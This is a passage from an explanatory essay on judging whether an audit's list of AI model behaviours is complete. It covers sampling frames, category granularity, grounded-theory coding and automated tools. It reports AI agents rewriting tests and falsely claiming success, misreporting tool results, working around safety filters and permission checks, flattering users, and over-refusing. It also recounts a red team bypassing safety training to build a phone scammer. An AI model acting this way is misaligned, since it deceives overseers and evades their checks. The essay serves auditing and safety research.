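# When a list of an AI model's behaviours is complete enough to audit

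## What a behaviour inventory is and what "complete" can mean

A behaviour inventory is a list of the kinds of behaviour that auditors have found in an AI model, each with a name and a definition. The auditors may work for the company that built the model, a government institute or an outside firm. They compile the list mostly by reading transcripts. A transcript is the record of one conversation, or of one task the model carried out as an agent with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The auditors usually stop reading and treat the list as finished once further transcripts show no new kinds of behaviour. Much of the later safety work covers only the behaviours on the list, so it matters whether the list is complete, and in what sense.

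### What goes on the list

Many of the behaviours that auditors list are mundane. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe 20 categories that they tracked in ChatGPT conversations for its maker, OpenAI. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful handling of a vulnerable user, such as hate, help with violent crime, or feeding a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly about honesty. "Misrepresenting Work Completion" covers cases where the model claims to have finished a task that it has not finished, and "Confirmation Hacking" covers cases where it asks for needless clarification instead of doing the task. In live traffic of the GPT-5.4 model, false reports of finished work came up about 259 times per 100,000 replies, and extremist content fewer than 5 times.

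Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sorts the results of an automated audit under headings that include cooperation with misuse, misleading users, and inappropriate uncooperative behaviour (for example, refusing a harmless request). Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use and found that in rare cases the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. All this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and none of it has a counterpart among OpenAI's 20 chat categories. A coding agent can go wrong in different ways than a chatbot can, so a list made for one has to be changed before it fits the other.

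### How reading produces the list

The method comes from interview research. An analyst reads a transcript, marks a passage and gives it a label, a process called coding. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a program that fails a test, but instead deletes the test and reports that everything passes. The analyst labels this "false report of success". Forty transcripts later, another agent says it has emailed a supplier, but the log shows no email. The analyst can widen the old label to cover both cases or create a new one, and either way must write down the rule so that a colleague would make the same choice. The labels, definitions and rules together make up the codebook. Analysts split and merge categories as they read, and when they change a definition, they have to go back to the transcripts they have already coded.

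These rules can be specific. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, used an automatic classifier to detect flattery (researchers call it sycophancy). The classifier checked whether the model pushed back, held its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found flattery in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality. Programs now commonly do this kind of labelling. Each of OpenAI's 20 categories has a grader, a fixed set of instructions that another language model uses to label each reply.

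### Why an omission matters

An omission from the list starts to matter when the graders are fixed. Williams and colleagues take real conversations up to some user message, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and search those replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They add whatever they find to the list, fix a grader for each entry, and estimate how often each behaviour will occur after release. Those estimates can then inform the decision to release the model. Because a behaviour missing from the list has no grader, it gets no estimate or limit, isn't tracked in the monitoring after release, and looks the same in the results as a behaviour that never happens.

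OpenAI's own list had a gap of this kind. GPT-5.1 began using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI wasn't tracking this behaviour when it released the model, though Williams and colleagues later found that their audit would have caught it before release. Once the behaviour had a name, "Calculator Hacking", and a grader, the team measured it at 11 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 and 35 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4.

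OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious omission, from April 2025. An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance had liked it. OpenAI went ahead because of these results, although some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but it was not among the behaviours that OpenAI tested before release.

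Some safeguards work without a list. An agent with no network connection can't send data over the network, whether or not auditors have named that behaviour. The testers' unease about GPT-4o was also a useful warning that didn't come from a list. But vague unease is hard to weigh against good test scores, and naming the problem makes this easier. According to a 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment science blog, once researchers can point to an agent altering records or hiding a code change, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

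### Four things "complete" can mean

An auditor who calls a list complete could be making any of these claims:

1. The transcripts at hand yield no new categories. The last stretch of reading added nothing to the list, a state that interview researchers call saturation.
2. Little missing mass remains. Missing mass is the total probability of all the categories that nobody has seen yet. If each transcript shows one behaviour, it is the chance that the next transcript will show an unlisted one.
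3. Few categories are missing, counting each as one however rare it is.
4. No severe category is missing, whatever else may be.

Saturation describes only the transcripts that the auditors have already read, while the other claims are about transcripts that nobody has read. Missing mass also depends on the sampling frame, which is the population of conversations the auditors draw from and each conversation's chance of being drawn. For example, the same list may leave little missing mass for office users and a lot for teenagers.

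The claims can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A shop's chatbot has exactly 25 behaviours. Five are common and together make up 99% of its conversations. One of these five is flattering the customer, which it does in one conversation in ten. Each of the other 20 occurs once in 2,000 conversations, and one of them, giving out another customer's home address, is severe.

One team of auditors reads 100 random conversations and finds only the five common behaviours. The chance that 100 such conversations contain none of the rare behaviours is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A second team spends months attacking the chatbot with hostile prompts. It finds 24 behaviours, including the address leak, and then nothing new. It misses the flattery because hostile prompts give the chatbot little to flatter.

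| | Random reading | Months of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| New categories at the end of the search | none | none |
| Missing mass in ordinary use | 1% | 10% |
| Categories missing, of 25 | 20 | 1 |
| Severe category missing | yes | no |

Both teams reached saturation. The random readers can truthfully report that 99% of conversations will show nothing outside their list, but they have missed four fifths of the chatbot's behaviours. If the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day, the chatbot gives away an address about five times daily. The attackers' list is nearly complete, but it fails to describe one in ten ordinary conversations.

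The gap between missing mass and the number of missing categories can be much wider than this. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, tested their statistical method on an artificial worst case in which 5% of sessions fail and every failure is of a kind never seen before. The missing mass then stays at 5% however long testing runs, and there are always more unlisted categories. They also concede that a bound on missing mass doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. A very improbable unseen failure can still do enormous damage, so a small missing mass is not evidence that the list includes every severe category.

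Auditors can also make a narrower claim than any of the four. Before looking for new behaviours in live GPT-5.4 traffic, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred there at a rate of about 0.003% or more. This is a claim about the number of missing categories, limited to those that reach a minimum frequency. The minimum makes the claim testable but excludes anything rarer.

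The sense of "complete" an auditor needs depends on what the list is for. A company that wants to know how often its support staff will meet something unfamiliar should look at missing mass. If it plans to build one monitor per behaviour, the number of missing categories matters more, because each missing category will have no monitor. For an agent that can move money or delete databases, it is better for the list to miss forty harmless quirks than to miss severe behaviours.

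### A recognised problem

People who test AI systems know that their lists have gaps. Red teams, which attack a system on purpose to find its faults, say so most clearly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the main aim of AI red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's whole "harm surface", which practitioners call coverage. Coverage could mean more than one kind of completeness. It sounds closest to having few categories missing, though most red teams would presumably rather find one severe fault than a dozen minor ones.

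Kennedy and colleagues address the criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's own categories of harm over those users might suggest. Their remedy is to recruit the public, and 457 people enrolled in one such exercise in the United States in 2024. But outsiders can still end up working within insiders' categories. In a follow-up event, the organisers asked the best performers to produce failures in six risk categories from an existing typology, though they also asked them to judge how useful that typology was.

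*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's red team learned from more than 80 operations. One lesson is that new abilities can bring new categories of harm. Benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, can't reveal these because they measure "preexisting notions of harm". When language models became more persuasive, the team asked what a criminal could do with that ability, though no benchmark had prompted the question. The team got past one model's safety training with a prompt that contained a scam objective and persuasion techniques, then connected the model to speech recognition and a synthetic voice to create an automated telephone scammer.

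Other lessons concern the limits of such a search. There are so many attack strategies that adequate coverage is hard to reach. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a software tool, PyRIT, to try far more of them than people could by hand, but they still rely on human judgement to define new harm categories. Finding a prompt that draws out a harmful reply also leaves questions open, such as how likely similar prompts are to do the same. They complain that most safety research assumes a hostile user and overlooks systems that fail by accident with an ordinary one. The attackers in the chatbot example missed the flattery for this reason. Their last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. That is probably right, but it doesn't help an auditor with a deadline tell a list with small gaps from one with large gaps.

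A search that finds no new behaviours is weak evidence that an inventory is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams may miss important classes of risk, and that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. What a red team finds depends on its members, its instructions, the number of rounds it runs and the tools the model can use. Some developers barely commit to an open-ended search. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company's framework scores 7% on identifying unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, because the red teaming it describes stays within predetermined categories such as "harmful, biased, or disallowed outputs".

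In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel and Bucknall (2024) list sufficient testing among the unsolved problems. They ask how anyone could judge whether an evaluation was thorough and identify its blind spots. They note that behavioural tests give only a lower bound, because tests can prove that a model is able to produce a behaviour but do little to prove that it is unable to. The method that Li and colleagues published in November 2026 solves part of the problem. A developer can use it to determine when the missing mass of failures has probably fallen below a chosen level, but not how many categories are missing or whether any of them is severe.

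### A constructed audit of 400 transcripts

The following audit is constructed. No real model or team lies behind its numbers, and the later calculations all start from them.

Auditors draw 400 transcripts at random from a model's recent conversations. They label each transcript with one main behaviour, and plain competent help counts as a behaviour. The finished list has 40 categories. Twelve of them occur in exactly one transcript and six in exactly two. Statisticians call the first group singletons and the second doubletons, and they write the two counts as f1 and f2, so here f1 = 12 and f2 = 6.

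The remaining 22 categories account for 376 of the 400 transcripts, so the auditors have several examples of nearly everything the model commonly does. But the 12 singletons appeared in only one transcript each, and the 6 doubletons in only two. If the auditors had drawn a different 400 transcripts, they would probably have missed some of these 18 categories and found others that are not on the list.

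## Choosing what to sample and how finely to divide behaviours

The count of 12 singletons in the constructed audit depends on the model, but just as much on two decisions the auditors made before reading anything. They chose a sampling frame, drawing from recent conversations and not from, say, hostile prompts. They also chose a grain, meaning how different two behaviours have to be before they get separate names. Changing either decision would change the number of singletons, even if the model stayed the same.

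### A percentage needs a population

Red teams have had this trouble with a simpler measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, such as for help with a phishing site, that they get a model to fulfil. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a rate is useful only as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, testers have to specify a population of requests, the criteria for success and the conditions of the attack, including the number of tries allowed.

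The number of tries alone can produce a large difference in measured success rates. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded for 89% of requests, against 31% for an established rival attack. But they picked the best of 392 replies per request for their own attack and took a single reply for the rival. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues later put 160 harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up and no attack technique. They got at least one success for 83% of the requests.

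The population can also include requests that don't belong in it. Chu and colleagues wrote those 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Another request, filed under adult content, asks for tips on using dating apps, and answering it isn't a failure.

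A completeness figure such as "the missing mass is 3%" can't be interpreted unless the auditors say which conversations they drew from, which codebook they applied and how they ran the model. An auditor who draws 50 replies per prompt will find rarer behaviours than one who draws a single reply, so their figures aren't comparable.

### What a claim covers under each frame

Deployment logs come closest to the population of conversations most people have in mind, but they never contain all use. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. They excluded temporary chats, OpenAI employees, enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. They also used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A list of behaviours that is complete for these conversations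 doesn't cover how the model behaves when a law firm uploads contracts. The team also regenerated only one reply per conversation, so its estimates don't capture how users would react to the new model over several turns.

A list's completeness also depends on how likely each conversation is to be sampled. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. This filtering gives someone who talks to Claude all day no more weight than someone who tried it once. Users asked for personal guidance in about 38,000 of the remaining conversations, and a list of nine topics covered 98% of these. The 98% measures how completely the list covers topics, and it applies to Claude's users that spring, whom Anthropic describes as unrepresentative of the wider population.

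Logs also become outdated. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, though updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that natural shifts in what users ask are associated with worse performance after release. Outside auditors often have only old logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI logs. Forecasts this accurate are still useful, provided the auditors state that their sampling frame is WildChat.

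Auditors can write test prompts for situations that hardly ever appear in logs. If they write 500 and read one reply to each, their list can be complete for those 500 replies, but it's hard to say what else it is complete for, because nobody drew the prompts from a larger population. Models can also usually recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In the two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, the model's private reasoning included thoughts about the oversight process in 62% and 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% in real traffic. A list built from such tests may therefore include behaviours that occur only in tests and miss some that occur only in real use.

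The population of adversarial prompts is even less settled, since attackers change tactics as they learn what works. Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming as a way to prove that a behaviour exists, because that doesn't require a rate. A completeness claim based on red teaming covers only what one team could find with its tools in the time it had, and is weak evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. OpenAI keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 15.9% of the prompts in this set that test for hateful content, while such content appeared in 0.038% of its live replies. Hard prompts can also miss behaviours. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 produced any extremist content on the same set, although it appeared in 0.8 per 100,000 live replies from GPT-5.2 and 4.6 per 100,000 from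 GPT-5.4.

For agent tasks, the population has to include the agent's surroundings. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result can change what it does next. Auditors can't let an unreleased model act freely on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. At first, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after the team gave the imitator the original conversation, the matching code, examples of past tool results and read-only network access.

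A poor simulation can greatly underestimate how often a behaviour occurs. For the "Calculator Hacking" described earlier, the team's chat simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but live traffic had 35.2. The team attributes the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. So a list of behaviours from simulated agent tasks is, at best, complete only for those tasks with those simulated tools.

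Most auditors will want to use several of these sources. They can put everything they find on one list, but they should keep separate counts for each source. If the auditors add 100 attacks to their 400 random conversations and pool the singletons, the total describes neither ordinary use nor attacks.

### The same sample at two grains

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, show how much it can matter how finely items are divided, although they were studying prompts rather than auditing behaviours. To estimate how good the best possible prompt for a task could be, they collected short prompt fragments, such as "no filler words", and asked how many different fragments were still to be found.

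The search ran three times on each of five benchmarks and collected 60 fragments each time. A program then grouped each benchmark's 180 fragments by word overlap, which is the number of words two fragments share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two fragments counted as the same if their overlap was at least 0.5 at the fine grain, or at least 0.25 at the coarse grain. For example, the invented fragments "use no filler words" and "avoid filler words" share two of five distinct words, an overlap of 0.4, so they count as two units at the fine grain and one at the coarse grain.

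The researchers tracked novelty, which estimates the chance that the next draw is new by dividing the number of units seen exactly once by the number of draws. At the fine grain, nearly every fragment was its own category, so novelty stayed near 1 and the collection showed no sign of running out. At the coarse grain, novelty fell, and the same fragments gave finite estimates of the total number of categories, about 191 for the fact-checking benchmark HoVer and 550 for the instruction-following benchmark IFBench. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether such a collection saturates depends on the grain, not the task.

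Dividing behaviours coarsely did not produce a complete list. A sample of 180 fragments can cover at most 180 categories, so at least 370 of IFBench's estimated 550 were still missing. The estimated totals were also unstable. One benchmark's estimate was 337, but it ranged from 159 to 498 depending on which of the three searches was left out. It rose to 1,061 when a stronger model proposed the fragments, because that changed the sampling frame.

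The specific numbers don't carry over to behaviours, because word overlap is a crude test. It separates fragments that mean the same thing in different words, and a human coder would merge many of them. But the arithmetic applies whatever the units are. If the categories are so narrow that none is ever used twice, every new transcript will add to the list.

### Flattery as one category or sixteen

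Suppose flattery is the main behaviour in 24 of the 400 transcripts in the constructed audit. As one category, it is common and adds no singletons. The auditors could also divide it by topic (9 cases concern moral questions, 6 business plans, 4 poems, 3 code, 1 maths and 1 law), by user (13 beginners and 11 experts) or by strength (18 mild cases and 6 strong ones). Or they could combine these divisions, so that "strong flattery of a beginner's poem" becomes a separate category. The counts below are for the whole list, using one invented arrangement of the 24 cases.

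| Flattery divided by | Flattery categories | Whole list | Singletons (f1) | Doubletons (f2) | f1 / 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 40 | 12 | 6 | 3.0% |
| user | 2 | 41 | 12 | 6 | 3.0% |
| strength | 2 | 41 | 12 | 6 | 3.0% |
| topic | 6 | 45 | 14 | 6 | 3.5% |
| topic and user | 10 | 49 | 16 | 7 | 4.0% |
| topic, user and strength | 16 | 55 | 23 | 9 | 5.75% |

Dividing by user or strength alone adds no singletons, because each half still has plenty of cases. Dividing by topic adds two, for maths and law. Combining all three nearly doubles the singletons, which raises the estimated chance that the next transcript shows something new from 3% to almost 6%, even though no more transcripts have been read. The full combination also has 24 possible categories, of which 8 are empty, including strong flattery of an expert's poem. Calling that an unknown behaviour would be odd, since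 the auditors can already name it.

Real flattery is at least as uneven across subjects. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models praise users more than their work deserves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of replies on moral reasoning, 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. At these rates, 400 replies on each subject would include about 168 cases for moral reasoning and one for chemistry. Auditors who have seen excessive praise hundreds of times could easily have "excessive praise about chemistry" on their list as a singleton.

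The user's ability has a different role in that work, because a coder needs to know it to apply the label. Praise that suits a child who solves a simple sum is excessive for an engineer. The researchers tested this by measuring how reliably their score ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.863 when the score ignored the user's expected ability and 0.919 when it took ability into account. But on reasoning tasks, GPT-5.4 praised users of every ability level about equally often, in 55% to 60% of replies. So ability belongs in the definition of flattery, and there is much less reason to make "flattery of experts" a separate entry.

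### What coarse categories hide

Coarse categories saturate sooner and take less reading, but one label can cover behaviours that need different remedies. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared two behaviours often called sycophancy: agreeing with a claim the model knows to be false, and lavishing praise on the user. A model that answers "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" does both. For each behaviour, they computed the average difference between the model's internal activity with and without it, then added that difference while the model wrote its answer. Adding the difference for one behaviour increased that behaviour but barely changed the other. They found the same pattern in three models, mostly on sums and simple facts. So a developer who trains away false agreement can't assume that the praise will go too.

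Merging several behaviours into one category can hide how each of them changes. OpenAI's list has separate entries for falsely claiming to have finished a task, misreporting what a tool returned and pretending to be working in the background. According to Williams and colleagues, false claims of finished work barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 256 to 259 per 100,000 replies. Misreported tool results rose from 65 to 207, and pretended background work fell from 16 to 8. A single entry for "false reports about work" would have shown only a rise of about 40% (assuming no reply got two of the labels).

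Whether a behaviour counts as new depends on how finely the list divides behaviours. If the list had included a broad entry for deception about tools, auditors could have filed Calculator Hacking under it and reported no new behaviour in GPT-5.1.

On the other hand, a useful division doesn't always mark a separate behaviour. Anthropic found flattery in 25% of guidance conversations about relationships, against 9% overall. Spirituality had a higher rate, but relationships had the most cases, so the company built its training examples around relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 then flattered users half as often as its predecessor on that topic, and less often on the other topics as well. Anthropic cautions that it can't attribute the whole improvement to the new training data, since much else changed between models. Dividing the conversations by topic helped the company decide where to look, but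 there is no sign here that each topic needed its own fix.

Some distinctions between behaviours may be real but not visible in a transcript. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) proposed that models flatter in three ways: out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They prompted a model to act out each type in 948 situations. A judge model that saw only the text identified the type correctly 57.8% of the time, but only 18.7% of the time for conflict avoidance. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity was right every time from the fourteenth layer on. The different instructions used to set up the three types may explain part of that score. Without those instructions, the classifier was still right 96.7% of the time, though the situations then differed between types. Auditors who have only transcripts could not reliably tell the three types apart,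 so they should treat them as one behaviour.

### Rules for merging and splitting

These cases suggest rules that auditors can write down before they count anything:

1. Split two behaviours if they would need different fixes or different monitors.
2. Give a severe behaviour its own entry, even if it has only one example. Altering a customer's records should not disappear into "careless tool use".
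3. Merge two behaviours if coders can't tell them apart from the transcript.
4. Record topic, user and strength as tags on a category. The auditors can still report flattery by topic, and the tags don't create singletons.
5. Try the existing definitions before adding a category, and state which one wins when a passage fits two.
6. After any merge or split, recode every transcript the change affects.

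The order matters because merging or splitting behaviours easily changes the later statistics. In the constructed audit, merging 6 of the 12 singletons into 3 pairs leaves 6 singletons and 9 doubletons, and the estimated chance of seeing a new behaviour drops from 3% to 1.5%. Each merger may look sensible on its own, and an auditor with a deadline will tend to notice reasons to merge. Someone arguing for a bigger budget could raise the estimate by splitting behaviours.

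Splitting a behaviour into several types can also make a list look more complete. Williams and colleagues registered a hypothesis about GPT-5.4, along with rules for recognising a new type of misbehaviour. A new type would count against the hypothesis only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with 24 cases would therefore have counted, but not if it had been divided into three types of eight cases each.

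Auditors can't fix the categories in advance, because they find out what the behaviours are by reading transcripts, but this is much less of an obstacle to fixing the rules. They can develop the codebook on a first batch of transcripts, freeze it along with the rules, and take their counts from a fresh batch. If the second batch contains something that fits no definition, they add a category for it under the same rules and record the change. Where it's unclear how finely to divide behaviours, they can publish the counts at two levels of detail, as Spangher and colleagues did.

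## How analysts build inventories and decide to stop today

Most analysts who build these lists follow a loop from grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967. They take notes on transcripts, group the notes into categories, compare the categories with their existing codebook, recode earlier transcripts, and decide whether to continue. Analysts largely agree on how to do the first four steps, and programs can now do much of that work, but they agree far less about when to stop.

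### The coding loop

The analyst begins by writing free-form notes on each transcript, a step researchers call open coding. Husain and Shankar (2025) compare this to keeping a journal in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, a guide for teams that build products on language models. They want an expert in the product's field to write the notes, ideally one person with the final say. In their September 2026 revision, this person annotates at least 30 transcripts before looking at any suggestions from an AI agent.

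They also suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each transcript, because early errors cause later ones, though they accept noting every independent failure if there is time. This shortcut is sensible for someone fixing a product, but it can leave behaviours out of an audit. If an agent misreads a file and later falsely claims to have double-checked it, the notes will include only the misreading.

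Next, the analyst groups similar notes into categories (axial coding). Husain and Shankar consider this the most important step and let a language model help with it. But Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write the list before looking at any data.

The analyst then compares each new category with the codebook and uses the merging and splitting rules to decide whether it needs its own entry.

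When analysts add a behaviour to the inventory, they also need to check earlier transcripts for it. Suppose an analyst first notices in transcript 60 that an agent has altered a test to suit its own faulty code. The first 59 transcripts may contain the same behaviour, noted only as "tests pass". If nobody rereads them, the behaviour could be counted as a singleton when it occurred five times, which would make any estimate based on singletons inaccurate. Rereading is tedious, so it makes sense to automate it. Husain describes a tool called Error Discovery that checks earlier records for each new pattern while a person keeps annotating. It also uses the labels so far to choose what the person should read next.

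Husain and Shankar tell analysts to stop when further reviews no longer reveal new failure modes or change existing ones. This is stricter than stopping when no new categories appear, because analysts must also continue while definitions are still changing. They don't say how many reviews must pass without either kind of change. As a safeguard, they suggest a working pool of roughly 100 varied transcripts, which an AI agent picks by clustering the data. After the first 30 annotations, the agent searches the rest for likely examples of the failures the analyst has described, and the analyst accepts or rejects each one.

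That search helps sharpen definitions, but it makes a stretch without new failures harder to interpret, because an agent that looks for known failures will mostly find those. The varied starting pool helps with rare behaviours that occur in unusual conversations, but much less with those that occur in ordinary-looking ones. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a random pool of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time. A team that wants to fix its product's most common faults can accept that, but an auditor may not be able to.

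### Lists built by hand

Cemri and colleagues (2025) applied grounded theory by hand to more than 150 transcripts of systems in which several AI agents work together. Their list, called MAST, has 14 kinds of failure. Three annotators independently labelled 15 of the transcripts and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So different people could apply the definitions consistently, but their agreement is not evidence that the list is complete, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim that it is.

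The stopping decision is easier to follow in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which covers three tools that use a language model to fix reported software bugs. Two annotators read 50 transcripts from one of the tools and drafted nine categories, which took about 100 person-hours. Four annotators then coded 150 failed cases from all three tools, with two people on each case, and any of them could propose a new label at any time. This took another 620 hours, or about four per case. The annotators refined the definitions but needed no new categories, so they declared the list saturated for their sample. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.72 to 0.77.

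This is decent evidence for the nine categories, since a draft based on one tool also fitted the failures of two others. But the categories are broad. One of them, for defects in the details of a fix, can cover almost any programming mistake. In the example above, which also comes from this study, a tool whose fix had failed the tests rewrote the test script, and its output justified the change as a better match for real use. Liu and colleagues file this under "Iteration Anomalies", along with repeated edits to the same code. If no tool in the sample had tampered with a test, the list of nine would have looked just as complete.

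Their sample size doesn't show whether they found every kind of failure, either. They sampled 150 of 329 cases, a number they got from a formula for estimating a percentage to within about five points. The formula doesn't estimate how many kinds of failure a sample will miss.

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) listed 14 categories of failure for agents that write research reports. Five language models and a group of human experts had produced the list. The team then coded 36 records from two agents it hadn't used to build the list, found no new categories, and concluded that the list was saturated. Using unfamiliar agents made this a harder test than using more records from the original agents, but 36 records is a small sample. If one record in 20 showed a new kind of failure, a random sample of 36 would still miss all of them about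 16% of the time.

I'd worry more about an earlier step in that process, if the list were for an audit.

While building the list, the team discarded concepts that appeared too rarely. This keeps the codebook tidy but removes the singletons (concepts seen only once), which are the best sign that more behaviours remain to be found.

Other teams use a count to decide when to stop. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of agents whose code repairs pass the tests but aren't secure, the researchers stopped once two batches of 50 transcripts in a row had produced no new codes. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) decided in advance to read 30 transcripts for each of three models in each of ten scenarios. Roig read all 900 by hand and described four broad patterns of failure, such as guessing a database's structure instead of inspecting it. A fixed sample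 leaves open whether the next 100 transcripts would have added a fifth pattern.

### An automated version of the loop

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, automated nearly the whole loop. Their program, AutoTraceGT, works in rounds:

1. It draws 30 transcripts at random from those it hasn't read.
2. A coding agent reads each transcript in chunks of 50 messages and carries a memo from one chunk to the next. For each episode it writes a code of two to five words, the steps the episode covers and a short quotation as evidence.
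3. A second agent groups the round's codes into categories, defines them and records how they relate to each other.
4. A third agent manages the codebook. It adds each new category, merges it into an existing one, splits it or flags it, and logs the reason. Its instructions are to merge whenever a compatible category exists.
5. The program stops once additions have made up less than 20% of the manager's actions for two rounds in a row. Otherwise it starts another round.

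After the last round, a fourth agent writes an account of why the transcripts succeed or fail.

Like human coders, the coding agent can write notes that retell events without naming a behaviour, and its instructions address this. If the agent in a transcript requests the same directory three times, "requests directory listing repeatedly" is a bad code and "re-examines same ground without advancing" is a good one. The instructions also ban stock terms such as "hallucination" and any code that the coding agent could have written before reading the transcript.

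An auditor can check each merger in the manager's log. On a set of programming tasks, a category called "edit application errors" grew from 9 supporting examples to 84 by the tenth version of the codebook, after the manager merged ten proposed categories into it. Some of those categories concerned edits to the wrong file and others concerned broken syntax. An auditor who separates behaviours that need different fixes might well have kept those two apart.

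AutoTraceGT removes each batch of transcripts from the pool after coding it, so if a category first appears in the sixth batch, the program doesn't search the first five for it. The categories may still be sound, but the number of examples in each doesn't reliably measure how often the behaviour occurred.

### What its stopping rule allows

In the published algorithm, Lu and colleagues compare the number of new categories with a threshold, but in their experiments they apply the threshold of 0.2 to the rate of new categories per action. A count below 0.2 would mean no new categories, whereas new ones can still appear when the rate is below 0.2. Across 12 runs on transcripts from SWE-Agent, a tool that writes and repairs software, the median rate in the final round was 0.056, or about one new category in every 18 actions, and the highest was 0.167, or one in six.

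They chose a threshold of 0.2 because it was the smallest value at which every dataset finished within a reasonable computing budget. Nine of the 12 runs would also have met a threshold of 0.1. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, the stricter threshold took seven more batches on average, or about 210 more transcripts.

The rule can also stop the program very early. One run with GPT-5-mini stopped after six batches of the SWE-Agent transcripts, about 180 out of 2,000. On a customer-service dataset of 1,980 transcripts, the program stopped after three batches. That is about the earliest it could stop, because the codebook starts empty and the first batch therefore produces additions. The customer-service codebook cost $0.74 in computing, so an auditor could afford to keep reading well past the stopping point.

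An instruction to merge first could produce saturation by itself, so Lu and colleagues reran the SWE-Agent analysis with an instruction that treated adding and merging equally. They also switched off early stopping. The average rate of additions rose only from 0.125 to 0.129, and the run still met the stopping rule, but the codebook had 26 categories instead of 20. Codebook size also depended on the model doing the coding. With Gemini 3 Flash, the median SWE-Agent codebook had only 11 categories, and all of these codebooks counted as saturated.

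Repeated runs produced similar codebooks. Lu and colleagues ran each combination of dataset and model three times on separate transcripts. To compare two codebooks, they converted the text of each category into numbers, averaged these over each codebook, and measured how similar the averages were, with 1 as a perfect match. Codebooks from the same combination scored 0.923 on average, while the median for different combinations was 0.791. This shows that the program responds to the data and doesn't just produce a generic list of faults. It is only weak evidence that two runs found the same behaviours, because one missing category hardly changes an average over 20. The codebooks with 20 and 26 categories, for example, scored 0.957.

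### Saturated lists that miss behaviours

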